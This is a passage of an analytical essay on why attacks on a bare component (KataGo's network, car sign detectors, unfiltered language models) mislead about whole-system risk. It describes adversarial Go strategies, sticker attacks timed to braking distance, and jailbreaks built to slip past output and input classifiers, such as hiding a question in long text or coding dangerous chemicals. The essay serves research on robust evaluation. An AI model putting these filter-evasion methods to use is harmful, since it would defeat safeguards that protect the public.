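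Wu's attempt to reproduce the attack was stronger evidence against the original claim. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu found that the published positions made the bare network pass when it should not, but even a tiny amount of search stopped this completely. Possible explanations for the different results included a difference between versions of KataGo, the researchers' changes to the program, and a bug in the code KataGo uses to play matches against itself. Wu considered the bug quite plausible.

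### What the revised paper reported

According to the change log at the end of the final paper, Wang and colleagues responded in the second version by rerunning the tests of the passing attack "with configurations more similar to those used in actual match-play", adding a detailed account of the scoring rules, and introducing a new attack. They then based the claim about superhuman play on the new attack and changed "Professional-Level" in the title to "Superhuman".

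In the revised tests, the passing adversary won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used the more computationally demanding prediction of KataGo's replies, and 15% when it used the less demanding one. It won 8% against 16 visits and none against 32 or more. The attack therefore stopped working well before KataGo reached superhuman strength, and the revised tests did not reproduce the original win rate of more than 50% at 64 visits. Wu's finding was close to right but not quite complete, because replaying positions from old games only tests whether search avoids those particular mistakes. An adversary that correctly predicts an 8-visit search can steer the game towards mistakes that the search still makes.

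Beating the network without its search can be weak evidence about the whole system, because even crude programs can do it. The team wrote a program that played random legal moves along the edge of the board. It won 45% of games against the latest KataGo network when that network played black without search. A version of the network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to this program and to another that moved entirely at random. None of these simple programs did well against the latest network once it had 4 visits, and the older version also became much harder to beat.

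The team also wrote a direct defence, a rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. With this rule, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 games, even against the network without search. But the rule created a weakness in positions known as *seki*, where whoever moves first in a contested area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The defended KataGo could not pass, so it had to move and lost its stones. A further adversary learned to set up these positions and consistently beat the defended program, although it lost to KataGo without the rule.

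### The cyclic attack

The team then trained another adversary with the defence switched on. The adversary first played against successive versions of KataGo without search, and then the team increased KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072.

This adversary won by capturing stones. It built a small group that looked dead and lured KataGo into surrounding that group with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounded the ring over the next hundred moves or more. Until late in the game, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it usually did not. The value head often estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

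Wu suggested that the network may count a ring's *liberties* several times and so rate the ring as very safe. Liberties are the empty points next to a group of stones, and the group survives as long as it has at least one. Information about liberties spreads through the network from point to point along a group. In a ring, it may travel all the way round without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. Rings are rare in normal play, so training had seldom exposed the error.

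Against the bare network the cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games, almost the same score as the passing adversary. The two adversaries' results were very different when KataGo used search. At 4,096 visits the cyclic adversary won 95.7% of games against KataGo with the passing rule and 97.3% without it. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from at most 50 games each, so they could be off by ten percentage points or more, but even then they would be far above zero. At ten million visits KataGo takes over an hour per move on expensive home equipment, and this amount of search is in the range that Wu gave for competitions. During the dispute Gleave had asked the anonymous critic whether a win against 10,000 to 100,000 visits would be convincing, and the new attack won against more search than that.

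Tests on the bare network can also miss improvements in an adversary. At an earlier stage, after training against at most 256 visits, the same adversary won 99.8% of games without search and 72.6% at 2,048 visits. Later, it won about 96% at 4,096 visits. It had become much better at beating the full program, but its score against the bare network was already too close to 100% to show the improvement.

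People can also carry out the attack. Pelrine learned the technique from the adversary and, without help from a computer during play, beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, an independent Go program, at 100,000 visits. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The attack therefore requires less access than the threat model assumes. The adversary consulted KataGo's network on every move, but a person who knows the technique only needs to be able to play against the program. The adversary did poorly against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these rates are notable, since both programs almost never lose to top professionals and the adversary loses to amateurs.

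Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues (2022) also used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo adapted. Their adversary won 90% of games against the copy without search and 65% against it at 800 visits. The two programs shared no code, so a bug in KataGo probably doesn't explain both results. It is less clear that this attack beat a superhuman program, because nobody had tested the copy against people, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from strong professional to slightly superhuman.

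Lan and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo by adding two moves to the move history that its network receives along with the current position. KataGo then played badly with up to 50 search visits, even though the added moves made little difference to its 800-visit estimate of who was winning. In a real game, an opponent cannot choose KataGo's previous move, and one who could would make it play a terrible move or resign. Testing a component directly can therefore give the attacker abilities it would not have against the whole system, as well as removing the system's protections.

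### Why search stopped one attack and not the other

The bare network was confidently wrong in both attacks, so a researcher could not have predicted from its losses or its confidence which attack would still work once search was restored. The important difference between the attacks was how far ahead the program had to look.

A search can refute the passing trick by looking two moves ahead, because the game ends if KataGo passes and the opponent passes in reply. When the search tries that reply, it reaches a finished game and uses the true result, a loss, instead of the value head's estimate. The policy head gives the reply a low probability, so a search of a few visits may never try it, but a few dozen visits are enough.

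With a ring, KataGo makes the decisive mistake several moves before the capture. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, and the value head rates nearly all the positions in between as safe for KataGo, so a larger search mostly averages more copies of the same error. This is the systematic bias that Gleave had described in the dispute, although the evidence for it came from a different attack.

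Search helps against the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. More search also makes the adversary's predictions less accurate and might lead KataGo to build fewer rings, and either effect could lower the adversary's win rate. Testing fixed positions excludes both effects, so it gives better evidence than the falling win rates alone.

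But the adversary also adapted to search, apparently by learning to set traps beyond its reach. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 moves when the earlier version beat it at 1,600 visits. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at one million, and it still chose a losing move every time. The amount of search that protects KataGo against one adversary is therefore no guide to how much it needs against one trained to get past search.

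The passing attack beat the bare network in nearly 100% of games but won none when KataGo searched with 32 visits, so it would have been wrong to infer from the first result that the same attack would beat KataGo in a tournament. A guess that some attack would do so would have been right, since a later one won 72% of games at ten million visits. But the passing result did not supply the reason, because the later attack exploited a different weakness and worked even when KataGo could not pass early. The passing result did show that KataGo depends on its search, or on a special rule, to avoid that trick, which matters to people who play against the version without search.

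### Attacks on retrained networks

A low score against the bare network can also mislead. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, many of which Wu had prepared by hand. By May 2023 the original cyclic adversary won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against the newest large network without search, and none of 400 games against it with search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The 5.9% measured resistance only to the original attack, and even with search KataGo lost far more often to a new attack of the same kind.

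Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked several retrained networks, and the results again depended on the amount of search. Against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, their "gift" adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the number they consider enough for superhuman play. It wins without a ring, by inducing KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack wins much less often as KataGo searches more. Their "big" adversary, which uses larger and longer rings, still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against a stronger network from May 2024.

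They also tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. A new adversary, called "atari" after the Go term for stones that an opponent can capture on the next move, won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits. It was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train that network. It too became less effective when the network searched more, but the adversary from the ninth round remained more effective, winning 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

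A result such as "81% against a superhuman Go program" therefore applies to the program at 512 visits, and anyone who runs it at that setting should expect it to be vulnerable. The result doesn't measure the risk at 65,536 visits, where a different adversary might be the most dangerous.

The nine rounds also show that training worked better when combined with search. With 16 or more visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, as well as all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of these games. Tseng and colleagues found that with almost no search, the same networks kept losing to adversaries they had already played thousands of times. A researcher who tested only the networks without search would have concluded that the training had failed against those adversaries, even though 16 visits were enough to make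 it work.

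## An object detector without the rest of the vehicle

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera may take 20 images a second, and the software that receives the object detector's results combines them over time, as a Go program's search combines many estimates of a position. But most researchers who attack driving software have measured how often a doctored sign fools the detector in single images. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for studies in which an attack on a neural network made a whole vehicle fail. They read 50 promising papers in full and kept 21. Some of the rejected papers had tested only stored images, and others had attacked a vehicle without reporting how it then behaved.

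### From the camera to the brakes

The object detector processes each image separately and draws a labelled box around anything it recognises. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, so that 40 detections of a stop sign become one sign at one place. Detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so a tracker ignores brief changes. In Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. The planner uses the tracked objects to plan a stop at the line, and a controller turns that plan into braking.

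The tracker therefore compensates for most missed detections. If it is already following a sign and an attack makes the detector miss 30% of images at random, the chance that the detector misses all of the next six images is 0.3^6, or about 0.07%. If the attack makes the detector miss 90% of images, the chance is 53%.

Whether the car stops depends on where the detector misses the sign as well as how often. A car that brakes hard needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 20 metres from 35 mph. If the tracker has the sign before the car must start braking, the car can stop, and later misses make little difference. If the detector first finds the sign after that point, the car will cross the line even if it then sees the sign clearly. An attacker therefore needs to hide the sign from the distance at which the detector would normally find it until the car is too close to stop.

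### Fooled detectors in a car that still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often published attacks on stop signs still work when the detector is part of a whole driving system. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from a driver's viewing angle at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran the videos through four detectors, three from the YOLO family and Faster R-CNN, and calculated how often each missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the rates they had measured outdoors. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a braking controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

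The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates from 5.2% to 71.2% on the detector alone. In the simulator, none of them made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

The tracker always found the sign before the car reached its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. For example, the SIB attack on YOLO v3 worked well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images. With Apollo's settings, and if misses are independent, the chance that a tracked sign disappears over any given six images in that range is less than one in a million.

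Part of the gap between detector and car arises because the detector test credits the attack with every missed sign, including those the detector would have missed anyway. The 71.2% is an average over all nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the unaltered sign over the same ranges was 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. For YOLO v5, the miss rates were 41.0% with the attack and 26.0% without it. A fairer test subtracts the failures that occur without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of newer driving models that reason in words, does this by counting only deviation from the intended path beyond that seen in an unattacked run.

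Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence that an attack has no effect, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26% for that attack at that speed. Pooling all 150 runs lowers the limit to about 2% by the rule of three, but only for the average over this mixture of attacks, which includes one that barely worked on the detector. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. One lists no violations for unaltered signs at any speed, but a later one, restricted to cases where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The measured detection rates near the braking distance are a better reason to expect few violations than the number of runs.

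That reason depends on the car's settings. When Wang, Luo and colleagues made the car brake more gently, the unmodified FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. Gentle braking from that speed takes about 36 metres, and the attack hid the sign almost completely from more than 30 metres away. Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, since YOLO v5 found an unaltered sign in only a quarter of images between 35 and 40 metres. With hard braking, the same attack caused no violations under any of the three tracker settings they tried.

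The result also did not extend to pedestrians. An existing attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without being redesigned. At 35 mph, the car hit the pedestrian in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector. The paper's statement that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects" is therefore true only of its stop-sign tests with hard braking.

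### An attack designed around the braking distance

The earlier attackers had optimised their patterns to work equally well at every apparent size of the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues concentrated on the distances at which hiding the sign could affect braking, and gave more weight to the sizes that a camera sees most often. These are the small sizes, because during a steady approach the number of images at a given size falls with the square of that size.

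The redesigned attacks raised the violation rate from zero to around 70% on average. Either change alone raised it by less than 30 percentage points. The results varied widely with speed. On YOLO v5, the car crossed the line in all ten runs at 35 mph and eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph it always stopped, until a further adjustment to the pattern produced one violation in ten runs. A slower car can brake later, so the attacker has to hide the sign at closer range, where it looks larger and is harder to disguise.

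The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 62.3% of images overall, compared with 71.2% for the original attack on YOLO v2, which never caused a violation. But between 20 and 35 metres, the distances that mattered at 35 mph, the redesigned attack hid the sign about 98% of the time. A single average over all distances cannot show whether an attack works at the distances where the car has to decide.

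It was therefore wrong to infer from the detector tests that the original stickers would make this car run a stop sign, though it was right to suspect that some sticker would. In Go, the attack that still worked when the system used search exploited a different weakness from the attack that search stopped. Here, the successful attacks used the same methods against the same detectors as the failed ones, and the only difference was that they were optimised for the whole vehicle.

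The simulation could understate the danger because it deleted detections independently, as if by a separate coin toss for each image. On a road, consecutive images show the sign from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. When misses cluster, six in a row are much more likely at the same average rate. Other simplifications could overstate the danger. The simulated car relied on one camera, whereas a vehicle that also uses laser sensors might still detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues say that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear and that studying commercial systems such as Tesla's is an important next step.

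### Four cars on a parking roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on whole cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models with built-in sign recognition and ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the adversarial patterns on two public detectors and relied on the patterns also fooling the cars. Three attack methods, two detectors and five pairings of a car with a type of sign it could read made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should.

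Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, which the paper calls C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between detectors.

The 6.67% is therefore an average of many zeros and two scores of 100%, and it describes none of the cars well. On the C2, two of the six doctored stop signs defeated the display every time. No attack worked on the other three cars. The published transfer rates also did not predict which attacks would succeed. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its creators had used it to fool one unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but provided one of the two successes.

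Three runs per combination leave the success rates uncertain. Three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the outcomes, because the car already has many chances to detect the sign during each drive. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the changing daylight would have affected the attacks.

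The cars' anonymity also limits readers, who can't tell whether they own a C2, repeat the test on the same model or check whether its maker has fixed the problem. The researchers disclosed their results to the manufacturers and agreed not to say which car was which. Readers know only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four, so it is better read as a sign that the cars were ordinary than as a measure of how widely the results apply.

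### Hiding a sign and inventing one

While investigating the failures, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some of the cars kept signs in memory for much longer than an ordinary tracker, which drops a lost object within about three seconds. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. In what the team calls *spatial memorization*, the car stores the sign with its location and keeps it until the car has passed that location.

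With such a memory, one detection is enough. To hide a real sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To invent a sign that does not exist, an attack has to succeed at only one. If each of n moments is independent and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance of hiding a sign = p^n

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, hiding succeeds about 0.1% of the time and inventing about 99.9%. A detector test would score both attacks at 50%.

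The paper's own measures apply this idea to results that vary with distance. Let d be the distance over which the detector normally sees the sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) moments. If researchers have measured the success rate in n equal stretches of road, f_1 to f_n for a hiding attack and g_1 to g_n for an inventing attack, the estimates for the whole system are

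SysHA = (f_1 × f_2 × … × f_n)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − g_1) × (1 − g_2) × … × (1 − g_n)]^(m/n)

SysHA is the estimate for hiding attacks and SysAA is the estimate for inventing ("appearing") attacks. Speed matters a great deal in these estimates. Suppose a pattern hides a sign 80% of the time at every distance, the detector's range is 30 metres, and memorising takes one second. At 25 mph the approach contains about 2.7 moments, and the pattern hides the sign throughout the approach 55% of the time. At 5 mph it contains about 13.4 moments, and the figure falls to 5%. The parking-roof tests took place at 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars five times as long to find each sign as they would have had at 25 mph, so an attack that failed there might do better on a street.

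Wang, Xie and colleagues used these formulas to rescore the earlier attacks, averaging over typical road speeds and memorising times of up to a second. For attackers with full access to the detector, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. For the same patterns on six other detectors, rescoring lowered the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer to the results with the real cars.

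Rescoring also changed which attacks looked worthwhile. SIB had proposed one attack that hides signs and one that invents them. With full access, the hiding attack was about three times as successful per image, but the estimated success rates against the whole system were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for inventing. Another technique, meant to make invented signs work at more distances, raised the per-image success rate by 22% but the system estimate only from 98.2% to 100%, because a car with this kind of memory would nearly always have accepted the simpler fake.

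Memory cannot be the whole explanation for the failed attacks. C1, the only car that showed no such memory, resisted all six attacks, while C2 had the memory and was the only car fooled. The patterns may not have transferred to C1's detector. The formulas also treat the moments as independent, but consecutive views of a sign are not. If every moment in an approach had the same outcome, an attack with a 50% success rate at each moment would succeed half the time at both hiding and inventing signs. The true figures probably lie between these extremes, with hiding easier than SysHA suggests and inventing harder than SysAA suggests.

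SysHA can also count an attack as failed when the detector recognises the sign too late for the car to stop. The redesigned sign that made the simulated car cross the line in every run at 35 mph would score zero, because YOLO v5 detected it in every image between 5 and 10 metres. A car that needs 20 metres to stop gets no benefit from a detection 10 metres before the line. The formula is reasonable for a driver-assistance display, but for a car that brakes by itself, it should leave out distances shorter than the braking distance.

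### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work confirms that fooling a network often does not make the vehicle dangerous, and shows that the outcome depends on what the attacker wants the vehicle to do. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each program's decisions moved the car and so changed its later camera images. Printed patches on the road made all three programs stop the car for no reason. Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane all failed at first, even though they changed the neural network's predicted path.

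In two of the programs, a rule overrode the network when its predicted path pointed too far from the next GPS point on the route, and steered towards that point instead. When the researchers disabled this rule in the program called TCP, the patch worked and the car left its lane, so the rule had been protecting it. In the program called NEAT, the patch still failed without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands. Neither program had a similar rule to check whether the car had a good reason to stop.

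For TCP, the researchers could also sometimes show that even a better patch would fail. At 30% or more of the locations in one simulated town, the GPS rule alone made a steering attack impossible because it would override the network whatever the network predicted. This holds for every patch that acts through the camera, but not for an attacker who can also falsify the GPS signal.

Tests of invented signs support the other half of the calculation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to detectors. The pictures fooled the sign recognition of two commercial cars 97% of the time. They also caused needless emergency stops in every run, though only in simulation, where earlier attacks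 of the same kind caused none. One success may be enough to invent a sign, but those earlier attacks apparently did not achieve even one.

The software that processes a detector's output can also make an error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on recorded driving data in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and robots. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The detector still found the vehicle throughout, but the tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the old one, along with the car's past movements. The next stage then had too little history to predict where the car would go.

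Test systems that leave out details of the full vehicle can make an attack seem more or less dangerous than it is. Zhang and colleagues describe a published attack that made a prediction network expect a parked car to move, but they point out that Apollo, a self-driving system, would not run its prediction step on a stationary car. They also found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested on systems that combine several kinds of sensor, although many self-driving cars use such systems. In those cars, the camera may still detect an object that is missing from the laser data.

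In closed-loop tests, the same attack often causes unsafe driving in some runs but not in others. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines cars that share sensor data, where a malicious participant can shift the reported position of a vehicle. The attack raised the rate of unsafe outcomes, and some runs ended in low-speed collisions. In other runs, the tracker smoothed out the error, or the planner did not respond to a false vehicle because it was still far enough ahead.

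A test on physical hardware can still leave out parts of the system that affect safety. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports ten trials of each of several attacks on small robot cars, and some of the attacks pushed the steering well away from normal. The robots had one camera and no tracker or planner, so the network's output went almost directly to the wheels. The experiment confirms that a fooled network can steer a real machine in that setup. The 2023 test used a simulated car, but it included the tracking and planning that determine whether a missed stop sign matters.

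## A language model without its filters and account controls

Most jailbreak research attacks a language model with no filters around it, much as most research on driving software attacks a detector without a tracker. Filters stop most of these jailbreaks, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the jailbreaks weren't designed to get past a filter. Attacks designed for filtered systems do get through. Some of them need hundreds of thousands of attempts, so their danger depends partly on how many attempts an operator allows before closing an account. Most tests leave out this limit.

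### What a filter reads

An input filter can block a user's prompt before the model writes anything, but it has to classify the prompt without access to the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got past the input filter on Anthropic's Claude models by scattering a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking text.

An output filter reads the answer. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a filter that waited for the complete answer would delay the display. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a filter that estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and updates this estimate after every token (a word or part of a word). The system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. This filter does not read the question, so it can miss an answer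 that uses harmless names for dangerous chemicals when only the question explains the code.

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, which makes such codes easier to detect. Anthropic's version needed about 50% more computing than the pair of filters it replaced, because a larger model had to read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing needed by checking in two stages. The first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns the numerical activity inside the main model into an estimate of harm. It needs almost no extra computing because the main model has already produced those numbers. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The whole system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so the probe can raise many false alarms without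 annoying many users. The two stages also make less similar errors than a pair of separate classifiers.

Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more attacks and also more innocent requests. Since nearly all requests are innocent, even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. If its filter catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, it blocks about 500 innocent conversations a day, roughly five for every harmful one it catches. With an error rate of 1%, it would block about 10,000.

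Some operators deliberately block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the filter and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, which may answer it, so testers of Fable 5 have to record which model wrote each answer.

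### Ten jailbreak methods and six filters

Xin and colleagues tested how well published jailbreaks get past filters. They collected 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a benign prompt on the same topic. They then applied ten jailbreak methods to five small open models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every method to every model. Six filters checked the prompts, and five of them also checked the answers. The filters included OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and PromptGuard, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted to act as a filter. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

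The paper concludes that filters are effective and that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks. Its main measure is the *pass rate*, the share of all 417 prompts for which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. A prompt counts as a pass even when the model refuses it and the filter correctly lets the refusal through, so the pass rate is not the attack success rate of the filtered system.

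The published figures do set limits on that success rate. It can't be higher than the lower of the bare model's success rate and the pass rate, and it must be at least their sum minus 100%. The last column below gives these limits for five of the combinations.

| Attack and model | Success without a filter | Pass rate with OpenAI's filter | Possible success with that filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP on Mistral-7B | 98% | 28% | 26–28% |
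| Adaptive on GPT-4-Turbo | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM on GPT-4-Turbo | 90% | 32% | 22–32% |
| CodeChameleon on Vicuna-7B | 12% | 81% | 0–12% |
| DeepInception on Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 27% | 0% |

DeepInception never worked on Qwen, but its pass rate there is 27%. For CodeChameleon on Vicuna, the pass rate is almost seven times the success rate on the unfiltered model. Here the pass rate overstates the danger of the filtered system. When an attack nearly always works on the unfiltered model, as TAP does on Mistral, the pass rate is close to the true success rate.

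The same problem affects one of the paper's explanations. Xin and colleagues found relatively high pass rates for two Llama models that resisted most of the attacks, and suggested that the jailbreaks that succeed against these models are stealthier. But a model that refuses more often gives an output filter less harmful text to detect, which would raise the pass rate even if the successful jailbreaks were no stealthier. Researchers would need the detection rate among successful attacks alone to separate the two explanations, and the paper plots that only for Mistral-7B.

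Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For the PAIR attack on GPT-4o, PromptGuard flagged 99% of the prompts, so at most 1% could have passed, but the paper gives a pass rate of 29%. The five rows above are consistent with the detection rates published beside them. Such errors make single figures unreliable, but a few wrong entries cannot explain why attack success falls so much and so often when a filter is present.

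The finding that nearly every jailbreak method can be detected by at least one filter does not describe any real product. An operator has to choose its filters before an attack arrives, and a product that ran all six would be unusable, because PromptGuard also flagged every benign prompt in the test. A filter that blocks everything catches every attack, so PromptGuard alone is nearly enough to make the finding true.

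Without PromptGuard, the claim depends mainly on o3, which rarely let more than a few percent of prompts pass. However, o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the benign prompts and took about seven seconds and one US cent per sample. Llama Guard was much faster and wrongly flagged only 6%, but it let through 45% of the CodeChameleon prompts for Vicuna. Both models would probably flag fewer benign prompts in ordinary use, because the ones in the test were deliberately similar to harmful prompts, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

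Xin and colleagues ran the jailbreak methods as published. The methods were designed to overcome a model's refusals, and even the one called Adaptive adjusts to the model, not to a filter. The experiment is good evidence that someone who copies a published jailbreak into a filtered chatbot will usually fail. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows about the filter and rewrites the attack to avoid it.

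### Why attack rankings reverse

On GPT-4-Turbo alone, the Adaptive attack succeeded 97% of the time and ReNeLLM 90%. With OpenAI's filter in place, Adaptive never succeeded, while ReNeLLM succeeded at least 22% of the time. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside another task, which gives the filter less to recognise. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger reversal. An attack built for a whole pipeline of model and filters did worse than a standard attack on the bare model. But it succeeded 71% of the time on a pipeline where the standard attack never succeeded.

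A success rate on the bare model measures only how well an attack overcomes refusals. An attack on the full system must also get past the filters, and the changes this requires may make the prompt longer or less clear, so that it works less well on the model. A company that tried only its best bare-model attack on its product could therefore miss a different attack that succeeds against the product most of the time.

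For the same reason, a product whose model refuses few harmful requests may be safer than one with a stricter model, when only the first product has good filters. Jailbreak scores for bare models rank them by their refusal training. That ranking is useful to someone choosing a model to build on, but it does not show which chatbot is hardest to misuse.

### Claude with and without its classifiers

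Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic and could switch the layers of their own system on and off. They call their filters Constitutional Classifiers because they generated the training examples using a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In an automated test with jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training but no classifiers gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, reports 4.4% with the classifiers on, which means they missed about one in 20 of the model's failures.

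The 86% covers only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model, a version of a language model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The researchers removed all other prompts before the test, so the figure does not describe jailbreaks in general. The comparison is still fair to the classifiers, because the researchers tested both versions of the system on the same prompts and included some methods that were not in the classifiers' training data.

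The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations the system refused by 0.38 percentage points, too small an increase to distinguish from zero in a sample of 5,000. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same improved method to a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

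Another test used prompts that people had written to attack an early prototype with its classifiers on. A helpful-only model, which refuses nothing, failed on about 16% of these prompts, and the model with refusal training failed on about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues think the helpful-only model's rate was so low probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so even a willing model often did not provide the forbidden information. Attacks written for a full system can therefore seem less effective than they were when researchers replay them on one part.

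Refusal training appears to contribute only two percentage points here, compared with more than 13 for the classifiers. But the attackers were also trying to get past the refusals, so their prompts are a poor sample for measuring how well refusals stop people who simply ask.

The prompts came from a contest in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that obtains detailed answers to almost any question in a dangerous subject. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten test questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. The successful attempts did not include well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models.

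However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so hardly anyone would have wanted to use it. The paper's two most prominent results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the small increase in refusals was measured on a later version, which had faced only automated attacks when the paper came out.

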